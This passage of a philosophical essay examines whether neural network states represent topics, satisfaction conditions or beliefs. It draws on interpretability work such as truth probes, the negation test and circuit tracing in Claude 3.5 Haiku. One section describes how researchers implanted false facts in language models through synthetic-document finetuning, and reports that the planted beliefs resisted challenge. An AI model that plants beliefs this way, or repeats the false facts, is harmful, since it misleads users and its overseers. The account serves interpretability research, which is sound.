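Laakso and Cottrell studied tiny networks, but in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a similar claim about large modern ones. They proposed that networks trained for different purposes and on different data, even different media such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was that more capable models had higher similarity scores.

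In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can score higher even if they have nothing in common. Models with more units per layer score higher by chance when there are few test items. Models with more layers also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers to compare, and any of them could match by chance.

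To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the test items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled items produced. They used 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. The correction lowered the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Another measure counts how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model have captions among the ten nearest neighbours of the picture's own caption in the language model. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore matched the vision models more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

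This criticism hardly affects the colour experiments. Laakso and Cottrell used 627 samples, and each of their networks had one hidden layer with at most ten units, whereas some models in the later study had eight times as many units in a layer as there were test items. But the criticism does mean that high scores alone can't show that their result extends to large models.

Work from later in 2026 hasn't settled the matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the claim that models share only neighbourhoods. It reports that agreement on larger-scale structure also survived calibration and generally increased with model capacity, but that convergence weakened substantially under measures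 requiring closer agreement on distances. This is awkward for Laakso and Cottrell's view that points represent the same thing when they have the same distances to other points, because exact distances seem to be what large models share least.

Even complete agreement between models would not settle what their states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the disjunction problem to these findings. If a state could represent either dogs or dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, finding a matching state in a second model doesn't help us decide which. They conclude that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Similarity scores can also mislead people about how systems work, which Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue could explain why comparisons between networks and primate visual systems have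 produced contradictory findings. Landau and Keren recommend asking what a state does in a particular task and which later parts of the model use it.

### Labels for the features of a language model

A language model is a network that predicts how a text will continue. To study what its parts do, researchers have to identify and name them. A single hidden unit often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network to rewrite each pattern of activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large set. To label a feature, they look at the texts on which it is most active and describe what those texts have in common, or ask another language model to do so.

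A label of this kind works like a topic. If the texts that activate a feature most strongly all discuss the same bridge, a researcher will name the feature after the bridge. The researcher can then score the feature as a detector, which treats the label as a satisfaction condition. To do this, the researcher decides which texts in a varied set fit the label and checks whether the feature is active on all of those and no others.

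An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose researchers label a feature "Clifton Suspension Bridge", after the bridge in Bristol, England, and test it on 1,000 passages.

| What the passage is about | Passages | Passages on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| The Clifton Suspension Bridge | 50 | 45 |
| Bristol, but not the bridge | 100 | 30 |
| Other suspension bridges | 100 | 20 |
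| Anything else | 750 | 5 |

As a detector of the bridge, the feature has 45 hits, 5 misses and 55 false alarms. It catches 90 per cent of the passages about the bridge, but more than half of its firings are wrong. If the label is only a topic, we should expect 50 of the 55 false alarms, because a book about the bridge would include a good deal about Bristol and other suspension bridges. The other five would still need explaining.

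Someone who prefers the detector reading could widen the condition to "the Clifton Suspension Bridge, Bristol or any suspension bridge". This turns 50 false alarms into hits, but 250 passages now fit the condition and the feature fires on only 95 of them, leaving 155 misses. The narrow condition produces 60 errors and the wide one 160. If we weight false alarms more heavily than misses, the gap shrinks, and the two conditions tie when one false alarm counts as much as three misses. As with the sketch maps of three towns, the facts don't determine which weight to use.

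The result also depends on how active the feature must be to count as firing. Suppose it is strongly active on 40 of the 50 passages about the bridge and on two others. If researchers ignore weaker activity, they will report 40 hits, 10 misses and 2 false alarms, and the feature will look like a good detector of the bridge. But its weak activity on passages about Bristol may still affect what the model writes about the city.

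If a feature's label only names a topic, failing to fire on a relevant passage isn't an error, just as a book about one bridge doesn't have to discuss every other bridge. This makes a topic label easy to defend but not very informative. If the feature fired on only 5 of the 50 passages about the bridge, those 5 might still be the texts that activate it most strongly, and it would get the same label.

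Even on the detector reading, passages about the bridge satisfy the feature, not the bridge itself, so this reading also relies on the notion of a topic. To claim that the feature represents the bridge, we would need a further argument that connects the model to the bridge through the texts people have written about it.

Neuroscientists have similar problems with labels. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish a neural response's sensitivity to some property, its specificity to that property, its invariance to other properties and its effects downstream. In the bridge example, the 45 hits concern sensitivity and the 55 false alarms concern specificity. We could test invariance by checking whether the feature fires equally on a French passage about the bridge, or on one that describes the bridge without naming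 it.

An early test suggests that labels often fail as satisfaction conditions. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label single units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues interpreted each label to mean that the unit is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the units had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied. Newer features may do better than these single units, and a label that fails the "all and only" standard for a satisfaction condition could still correctly identify a topic. The finding about causal effects is more damaging, because neither a satisfaction condition nor a topic helps much to explain a model's behaviour if the unit has no relevant effect on it.

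In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan gives a reason not to expect a single correct label. On her view, the content that scientists assign to an inner state depends partly on what they want to explain. They will probably say that the state that sets off a frog's tongue represents a fly if they are interested in how the frog lives in its environment, but they may prefer to say that it represents a small dark moving thing if they want to know how the frog's visual system works. Similarly, someone who wants to find passages about the bridge needs to know how well the feature detects it, but someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour on texts about Bristol should care more about the 30 firings there. Scientists still can't assign whatever content they like. Egan says, for instance, that they could interpret a system's states as representing share prices only if the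 states tracked those prices.

Egan also thinks that a content label can stand in for an unfinished theory. A vision scientist may call a structure an edge representation before anyone knows how it works. Many feature labels probably have this status. She holds that once the theory is complete, the mechanism and its normal connections with the environment explain the system's success, and the label only helps people see how that explanation applies to the ability they set out to explain.

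### Replacing Texas with California

Researchers can test a label's usefulness by changing the feature it describes and watching what the model does. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They traced which features had contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas had activated a group that the researchers labelled "Texas", and features for the word "capital" had activated another group that makes the model name a capital city. Together these two groups made "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" by a path that bypassed the Texas features.

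To check this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", those for China produced "Beijing", and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". Replacements that weren't American states needed stronger activation to change the answer. So the Texas features affected the answer roughly as their label suggests, at least for this prompt. The researchers said their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

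Much of this fits Cummins's account of the cow in the barn. The Texas features are useful because they give the model access to the knowledge about Texas stored in its weights, including the name of the capital. Any other pattern with the same connections would have led to the same answer. But the Texas features also seem to be a replaceable part of a larger structure, since the features for "capital" worked with each replacement. Cummins allowed that a mental symbol could be a constituent in this way, but he gave that role little weight. The features look more like Shea's labels, which a thinker can combine and use to look things up. They needn't be words in a language of thought, since the tensor product encoding of 'Mary loves John' also lets us replace one person with another.

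The result doesn't require the features to refer to Texas. If a second model were trained on the same texts in a world without a Texas, where they were all works of fiction, it would end up with the same weights. Replacing its "Texas" features with its "California" features would still change "Austin" to "Sacramento". Nothing in that model refers to the real Texas, so reference can't explain the change. Both models share stored information and a way of retrieving it.

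Reference matters when we ask whether an answer is right. Suppose a model has learned from a bad almanac that the capital of Texas is Houston. The experiment would work just as well, changing the answer from "Houston" to "Sacramento". To say that "Houston" is wrong, we have to take the answer to be about the real Texas. The answer may be about Texas only because people use the word "Texas" for the state, in which case the model's features need not refer to anything. If the features do have Texas as their topic, we know which state's capital to look up. But the mistake is in the claim that Houston is the capital, and the Texas features alone don't express that claim.

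## Reading the states of trained networks as beliefs

A model that outputs that Houston is the capital of Texas seems to have a false belief, but we can't describe its mistake just by naming its topic, because a model that has learned that the capital is Austin has knowledge on the same topic. "Houston is the capital of Texas" and "Houston is not the capital of Texas" also share a topic, so we can't tell from the topic which one a model accepts.

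Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if researchers find the concepts 'kill' and 'humans' active in a system, they still don't know whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even the whole sentence would not tell them whether the system has it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is as the person believes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the person wants. *Are language models rational?* (2024) likewise distinguishes belief from other representational states by its standard of correctness, which is truth. So to read a network's state as a belief, we need to find a content that can be true or false and show that the network takes it to be true.

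### Beliefs as applied representations

In his 1996 book, Cummins explains how a system can have true or false beliefs even if its representations are neither. He treats an attitude as the application of a representation to a target, which is whatever the system is using the representation to stand for at the time. The chess machine's grid for the position P3 isn't true or false. But when the program stores that grid as the position after a series of moves, the machine falsely believes that the position after those moves is P3. If it stored the same grid as the current position, it would believe that the current position is P3. The machine doesn't need a sentence in its memory for either belief.

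A simpler case is a program with a storage location for whatever sound is occurring now. When a bell rings, the program puts |bell| in that location. If the program can use this as a premise in reasoning but not as a goal, it believes that the current sound is a bell, although its only representation stands for a bell. A similar arrangement could in principle produce a lasting belief. A program with a location for Socrates's properties could hold |Greek| and |philosopher| there, though Cummins thinks the human mind surely has no such built-in location.

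Two beliefs can have the same content but different targets. One mechanism might have the function of representing what is in the basket, and another the function of representing where the cat is. If the first produces a representation of the cat and the second a representation of the basket, both result in the belief that the cat is in the basket. If they swapped representations, both would be wrong.

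Cummins therefore rejects the common view that a belief gets its content from an inner representation with the same content. He agrees that belief requires representation, but he thinks the belief's content comes from the representation and the target together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has nevertheless listed him among the prominent advocates of a representational approach to belief, which it describes in much the same terms as the view he rejects.

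On this account, a body of knowledge that has only a topic can help produce beliefs that are true or false. In the Texas example, the model's state for Houston would be the representation and the capital of Texas would be the target. But it is hard to say what makes the capital of Texas the target. The chess program's designers gave each storage location its function, whereas training gave a language model the general ability to continue texts. If the function of the relevant mechanism is to represent the next word, its target is a word, not a city, and "Houston" is correct whenever the text continues that way. Cummins (1992), in *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, had already separated the problems of representation, targets, and truth conditions for attitudes. For language models, the problem of targets seems the hardest. Chalmers also finds it tricky to say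 whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks they can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world.

### One state for two propositions

Cummins argued in *Methodological Reflections on Belief* (published online in 2009) that believing p and believing q may be the same cognitive state even when p and q are different propositions, according to Yates's review of *The World in the Head*. In Twin Earth cases, people use sentences with different truth conditions to express states with the same cognitive content.

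A similar case could arise with networks. Suppose two copies of a network each watch a different barn through a camera and receive the same images. Their internal activity is the same, and each takes the door of its own barn to be open. They take different propositions to be true, since one door could be open while the other is shut and its camera is pointed at a photograph of an open door. No test of the networks' activity could tell us which of them is right, so even a perfect test would show only what a network takes to be true.

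For such cases, Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the system's environment or assigning a content that doesn't depend on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". For the barns, we might say each network believes the door in view is open.

Cummins's argument doesn't extend to a proposition and its denial, at least for a single network in a single setting. If the network can act differently when it takes the door to be open than when it takes it to be shut, something inside it must differ between the two cases. So someone can accept that one state may serve for two propositions and still expect the belief in a proposition and the belief in its denial to be different states.

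### Interpreting the whole system

Another way to assign beliefs starts from the system as a whole. Chalmers traces this approach to Davidson, who asked in 1973 how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. In 1974 David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. Daniel Dennett later proposed taking the "intentional stance" towards a system, which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

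Almost any behaviour would fit some set of strange beliefs and desires, so an interpreter needs a rule for choosing among them. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), Davidson held that we must begin by assuming that the person's beliefs are mostly true and largely coherent. Lewis thought we should also ascribe the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. If a model had learned from an almanac that wrongly listed Houston as the capital of Texas, Lewis's rule would let us ascribe that false belief to the model.

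Interpretation gives beliefs truth conditions without requiring an inner sentence for each one, so it is compatible with the idea that stored knowledge has only a topic. But Cummins objects to defining representation through interpretation. Cognitive science uses representations to explain rational thought, so if we define representation in terms of rationality, as he takes Dennett to do, the explanation is circular. This is a good objection to an interpretive account of representations, but it has less force against someone who uses interpretation only for beliefs and explains the representations that produce behaviour in some other way.

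Egan holds a related view, that the content of an inner state depends partly on what we want to explain. For her, "this activity represents the statement as true" would be a gloss on an account of how the network works. The gloss would need support from how the activity varies with the statements and how the network uses that activity. Unlike Davidson, she assigns contents to particular structures and not just to the person or system as a whole.

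*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies a behavioural definition of belief to language models. It follows Eric Schwitzgebel's suggestion that a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things consistent with it. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure whether models' answers were accurate and logically coherent. Larger Claude models tended to do better, although Claude 1.2 broke the trend and was the most accurate and coherent model tested. On the behavioural definition, these answers are evidence of beliefs that can be true or false, but they don't identify any state inside the model.

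Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can show what a language model believes. To find out which of two things a person thinks more likely, we can let her choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. When they wrote, they also thought that language models' behaviour was too limited to interpret. Models now write software and use tools, so there is more behaviour to interpret, but a model could still act as if a claim were true without believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model.

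### Looking for propositions inside

Chalmers distinguishes finding the concepts a system uses from finding its attitudes to propositions. He calls the second propositional interpretability. His long-term aim is "thought logging", which means recording what a system believes, wants and supposes over time. In a chess game, the log might include the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

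A thought log would not require a language of thought. Chalmers allows that a network can hold lasting beliefs in its weights and make particular judgments in its passing activity. This division fits Cummins's view that a network's knowledge is in its weights. Chalmers also counts map-like states as attitudes in a broad sense, because what they represent can be true or false. Cummins would say that a map is accurate to some degree, and that the question of truth arises only when the system applies the map to something.

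Some of the work Chalmers describes already goes beyond concepts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activity and another to find countries, then used a further probe to match names with countries. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. The same four concepts would be active if the text swapped their countries, so a list of concepts doesn't show who lives where. A method that recovers the pairings finds something that can be true or false, but only for a small set of claims whose form the researchers chose in advance.

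A study by Kenneth Li and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity, such as whether square e4 held a black tile. When they changed the activity to indicate a white tile on e4, the network made moves that fit a board with a white tile there. The topic, the tile on e4, was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the moves changed. The network seems to use a state that can be true or false, in a domain small enough for researchers to know all the facts.

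Another experiment shows why one successful change isn't enough to establish that a model represents a proposition. Researchers can edit a language model so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and it then advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method doesn't seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition. The edit seems mainly to have changed what the model produces after certain words.

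### The negation test

Negation is a simple way to check whether a probe has found topic or truth. "Paris is the capital of France" and its denial have the same topic, so a probe for truth has to distinguish them, but a probe for topic should not.

Researchers usually train a truth probe by giving a language model many statements, recording its activity at the end of each one, and fitting a classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones. If the classifier takes a weighted sum of the activations, its weights define a "truth direction", along which true statements get higher readings than false ones. Because the researchers supply the statements, the probe can show at most how the model marks a proposition they have chosen, not which proposition the activity represents.

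Herrmann and Levinstein describe an early method that failed on negated statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that accurately classified statements, none of which contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they trained the probes on some other negated statements. The probes had detected a feature that correlated with truth in statements without negations.

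Collin Burns and colleagues trained their probe without labeling statements as true or false. They relied mainly on coherence, which requires, for example, that a statement and its negation not both come out as probable. This seems to build the negation test into the training, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method was fragile too. Part of the problem is that many properties other than truth are coherent in this way. For a consistent work of fiction, "true in the story" separates most statements about the story from their denials just as "true" does.

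An invented example shows how a probe can classify one kind of sentence perfectly and fail on another. Suppose a network's activity contains two numbers, A and B. A is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. B is 1 if the city is in the country mentioned and −1 if it isn't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe calls a statement true if its total is above zero.

| Statement | A | B | A + B | A + 2B | 2A + B |
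|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

All three probes get the first two statements right, because A and B are equal in statements without "not", so training on such statements can't show which probe is best. On the negated statements, the probe that uses A + B gives no answer, the one that uses A + 2B gets both wrong, and the one that uses 2A + B gets both right. B contains more than a topic, since it distinguishes France from Spain, but it is the same for "Paris is in France" and its denial.

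Real models contain something similar to A and B, and the balance between them changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe 1 if every true statement got a higher reading than every false one, 0.5 if the ranking was no better than chance, and 0 if it was completely reversed. In their main example, a 32-layer Llama model, probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on new statements without "not". But probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated statements, consistently classifying true ones as false and false ones as true.

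Probes from the middle layers classified both affirmative and negated statements well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses on negated statements, like B, explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, while the direction that works for both kinds, like A, explained about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the second direction explained more. The network may therefore represent whether a city and a country go together before it represents what the sentence claims about them. The early probes found a correlate of truth that fails the negation test. The middle layers contain a better candidate for a state that represents a simple factual statement as true.

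This candidate still has limits. Truth directions emerged later for arithmetic and for statements that required counting how many of several cities were in a country. Probes generalised much less well when statements took more steps to check. Asking the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the directions significantly. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which examined small language models, reports that a single direction did worse relative to a full linear probe when the model could produce fewer of the facts. We would expect this if the direction depends on what a model knows, but it also means that a poor reading may show ignorance rather than disbelief.

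### Four standards for belief

Negation is only one test, and a state could pass it without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an inner state to count as belief-like, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. **Accuracy:** readings of the state should mostly be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
2. **Coherence:** the readings should be nearly consistent, should stay the same when someone rephrases a statement, and should cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
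3. **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. **Use:** the model should use the state in deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, but thought that would be too hard to test. They hope researchers can eventually take a method that works for true beliefs and use it to find false ones.

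Accuracy also can't show that a state concerns truth, because researchers test on settled facts, where other properties coincide with truth. For example, the true statements may also be the ones that the scientific community accepts or that anyone can easily check online. Rephrasing statements helps test coherence. A reading that changed between "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" would depend on the wording rather than the situation described.

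The middle-layer direction that Poulis and colleagues found meets the standards of accuracy and coherence fairly well for simple facts about cities. It does less well on uniformity, because a probe that works for single facts may fail when the model has to count or calculate. A probe's score alone doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The Othello experiment tested this by changing the network's activity and observing its moves.

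### Implanting false facts

Researchers can separate what is true from what a model takes to be true by deliberately giving the model a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts, such as that people should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They measured how deeply a model believed a fact by whether it applied the fact in related tasks, whether it held to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembled its activity for true ones.

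The researchers compared three ways of getting a model to treat a claim as true, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. The first stated the claim in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They wrote 20 prompts for each claim and used the most convincing. The second edited the parts of the model associated with the claim. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that assumed the claim was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to statements that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

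To test for wider effects, Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, among other tasks. Editing mostly failed to produce consistent effects. Prompted models and those trained on documents usually applied the false fact, even when nobody mentioned it. These results are hard to explain by topic alone, because a model that knew the correct baking temperature would also know about baking, so something in the model had to favour the false 450°F over the correct 350°F.

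The prompted models often gave up the false fact when another model argued against it over four turns. Models trained on documents gave up some of the least plausible facts but usually kept the others, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Telling them that their training had included something false, and that they should reason from first principles, lowered their belief only slightly. In a separate test on a Qwen model, more time to reason made little difference.

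Some of the beliefs were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Chalmers compares cases where a model's verdict depends on the prompt to what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief but may have beliefs relative to a context. That description seems reasonable here. Both tasks were about gravity, so calling the model's knowledge "knowledge about gravity" would hide the inconsistency.

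Slocum and colleagues then applied truth probes they had trained on general knowledge. For most kinds of fact, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the correct claim as false. This counts against the idea that such probes respond only to what is true or widely accepted. But the probes gave much the same result for claims stated in the prompt, which models tended to abandon under pressure. These probes therefore don't distinguish a lasting belief from something a model accepts for the length of a conversation.

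A stricter test looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

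As Slocum and colleagues point out, a probe that picks out implanted falsehoods hasn't shown that the model disbelieves them. Their synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this difference. The behavioural tests and the probes make a good case together, though not separately, that the model took the implanted claims to be true, at least the plausible ones.

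### Separate worlds, prompts and roles

*Social Priors* (2026) combines implanted beliefs with the negation test. It took a truth direction from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied it, unchanged, to versions that further training had given different beliefs. Each version held one of four "worlds" to be true and the other three to be false. If the direction measures what a model accepts, negating the claims should lower the reading for the model's own world and raise it for the others. This happened for all 12 targets that the researchers could test.

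Topic can't explain this result, because negating a claim leaves its topic the same. A simple correlate of real-world truth can't explain it either, because models with different training gave different readings for the same claims. The readings therefore seem to reflect which claims a particular model takes to be true. They are less reliable for single statements. On 200 ordinary held-out statements, for the median model, a threshold that accepted only 1 per cent of the false statements accepted only half of the true ones, and a threshold that accepted 5 per cent of the false statements accepted 76 per cent of the true ones. The readings also don't show by themselves that the model uses this direction when it generates text.

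Training can make a model believe facts in its prompt more strongly, but apparently not as strongly as facts it has learned from documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents that assumed the truth of a fact stated in the prompt, so that it would learn to treat such facts as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs still didn't withstand push-back over several turns. Training a separate model on 10,000 documents about each fact produced beliefs that withstood push-back better.

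Role-play raises a similar question about what a truth probe measures. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements also ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, with scores of 0.92 and 0.99 for two models. The paper warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. It also reports a probe that separated falsehoods people of an earlier era believed from claims they would have considered false. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, so a model can represent a claim as accepted in a certain era without representing it as true.

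Cummins's account suggests why prompts and roles are difficult to interpret. Suppose a model is playing a medieval astronomer and says that the sun goes round the earth. The model has made an error if its target is how the heavens move. If its target is what the astronomer would say, it has represented that correctly, even though the sentence is false. Similarly, a prompted model that recommends 450°F for a cake may be representing what holds in the conversation rather than how people should bake. To choose between these interpretations, we would have to find out what the rest of the model uses the state for. We could check, for example, whether the model would still set an oven to 450°F after the role-play had ended.
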